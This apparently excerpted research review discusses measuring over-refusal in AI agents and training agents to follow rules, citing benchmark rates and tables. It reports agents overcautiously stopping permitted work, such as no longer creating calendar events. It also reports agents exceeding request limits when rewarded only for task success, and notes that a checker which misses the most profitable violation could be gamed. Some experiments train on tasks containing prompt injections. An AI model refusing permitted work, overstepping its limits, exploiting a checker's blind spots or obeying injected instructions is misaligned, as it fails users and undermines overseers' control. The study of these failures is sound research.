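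To measure needless stopping, a developer has to separate it from ordinary failure. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), Asif and colleagues count over-refusal only if the record shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted. They sort runs into safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal and runs left unresolved because of a technical fault. In their preliminary results, GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2 per cent and an over-refusal rate of 7 per cent. The corresponding rates were 4 and 17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 58 and 33 per cent for Mistral Large 3.

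Across all 13 models, the two error rates rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.87. OR-Bench found the opposite pattern in chat models, where those that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. In long runs, both errors may come from losing track of what is currently permitted, so a model that follows the situation better would make fewer of both.

### Training agents to comply

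Evidence from training is limited. Shen, Yu, Li and Shi, and Elkoussy and Perez all trained agents to comply, but they used models of at most 8 billion parameters and exact checks written as programs. None of these experiments gave priority to a language-model grader that misclassifies some steps.

Shen's experiment reports task success, violations and needless restraint together. The agent, Qwen3.5-4B, completes jobs with the help of an outside service. Its instructions limit how many requests it may send to the service, but its tools let it send more, and the extra requests produce more real work. In the penalised version, any violation during the run subtracts 1 from the reward. Each task also has a version with a higher limit, to test whether the agent uses the extra requests when they are allowed.

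| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, low limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tasks completed without a violation, low limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, high limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Runs that made lawful use of the higher limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The penalty reduced violations without making the agent overly cautious, though the agent did slightly less useful work than one trained on task reward alone. The penalty only partly removed violations that a model had already learned. On a new type of task, where an approval changed the rules partway through, the agent completed 62.5 per cent of runs safely, up from 27.1 per cent with task reward alone.

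In theory, Shen's penalty makes compliance the best choice if the penalty exceeds $\Delta$, the extra reward that the best violating run earns over the best compliant one. If the check missed a random share $m$ of violations, the penalty would have to exceed $\Delta/(1-m)$, so missing 10 per cent would raise the required penalty by only 11 per cent. But if the check always missed the most profitable violation, no penalty would be large enough.

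Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks with computer commands. Violations averaged 0.66 per run with their method and 3.71 with task reward alone. The agent trained with their method also took about 13 productive actions per run instead of 4, so it was not passive. Task success was 9.7 per cent with their method and 12.2 per cent without it, a difference within the noise. Because success was so low in both cases, the experiment is weak evidence about how compliance affects a capable agent's task success.

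Elkoussy and Perez gave compliance half the weight in the reward and divided the rest between correct answers and similarity to a reference run. Accuracy on their full benchmark rose from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent, and the compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775. The rules describe the correct procedure for artificial arithmetic tasks, so following them helps the agent succeed. The result doesn't show what happens when a rule conflicts with the task.

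A constraint can also be hard to enforce. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trains a clinical agent with a Lagrange multiplier on safety. The multiplier would have grown large enough to destabilise training, so the researchers capped it at 6. They acknowledge that the capped multiplier does not strictly guarantee that the agent meets the safety limit.

Like the larger coding model trained with a version of GRAFT, Yu's agents learned from fixed sets of runs, so they could not search for the checker's errors during training. The table shows averages over three training runs on tasks containing prompt injections.

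| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 37.2% | 10.3% |
| Successful attacks | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| Tasks completed | 35.5% | 39.9% |

The same program supplied the training signal and counted the violations, but the benchmark scored the attacks separately, so the improvement is probably real. In a control where the rejected runs contained no violations, 31.9 per cent of runs still broke a rule.

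Success on travel tasks fell from 33.3 to 16.7 per cent in the one training run for which Yu gives separate figures, a drop that is not visible in the average. The agent stopped creating calendar events and failed every travel task that required one. The training runs had included 25 legitimate uses of the calendar tool, so a few permitted examples were not enough to teach the agent when to act. Yu recommends keeping the program active after training to block forbidden calls. It intervened in 8.8 per cent of the agent's runs after training, down from 39.2 per cent before.
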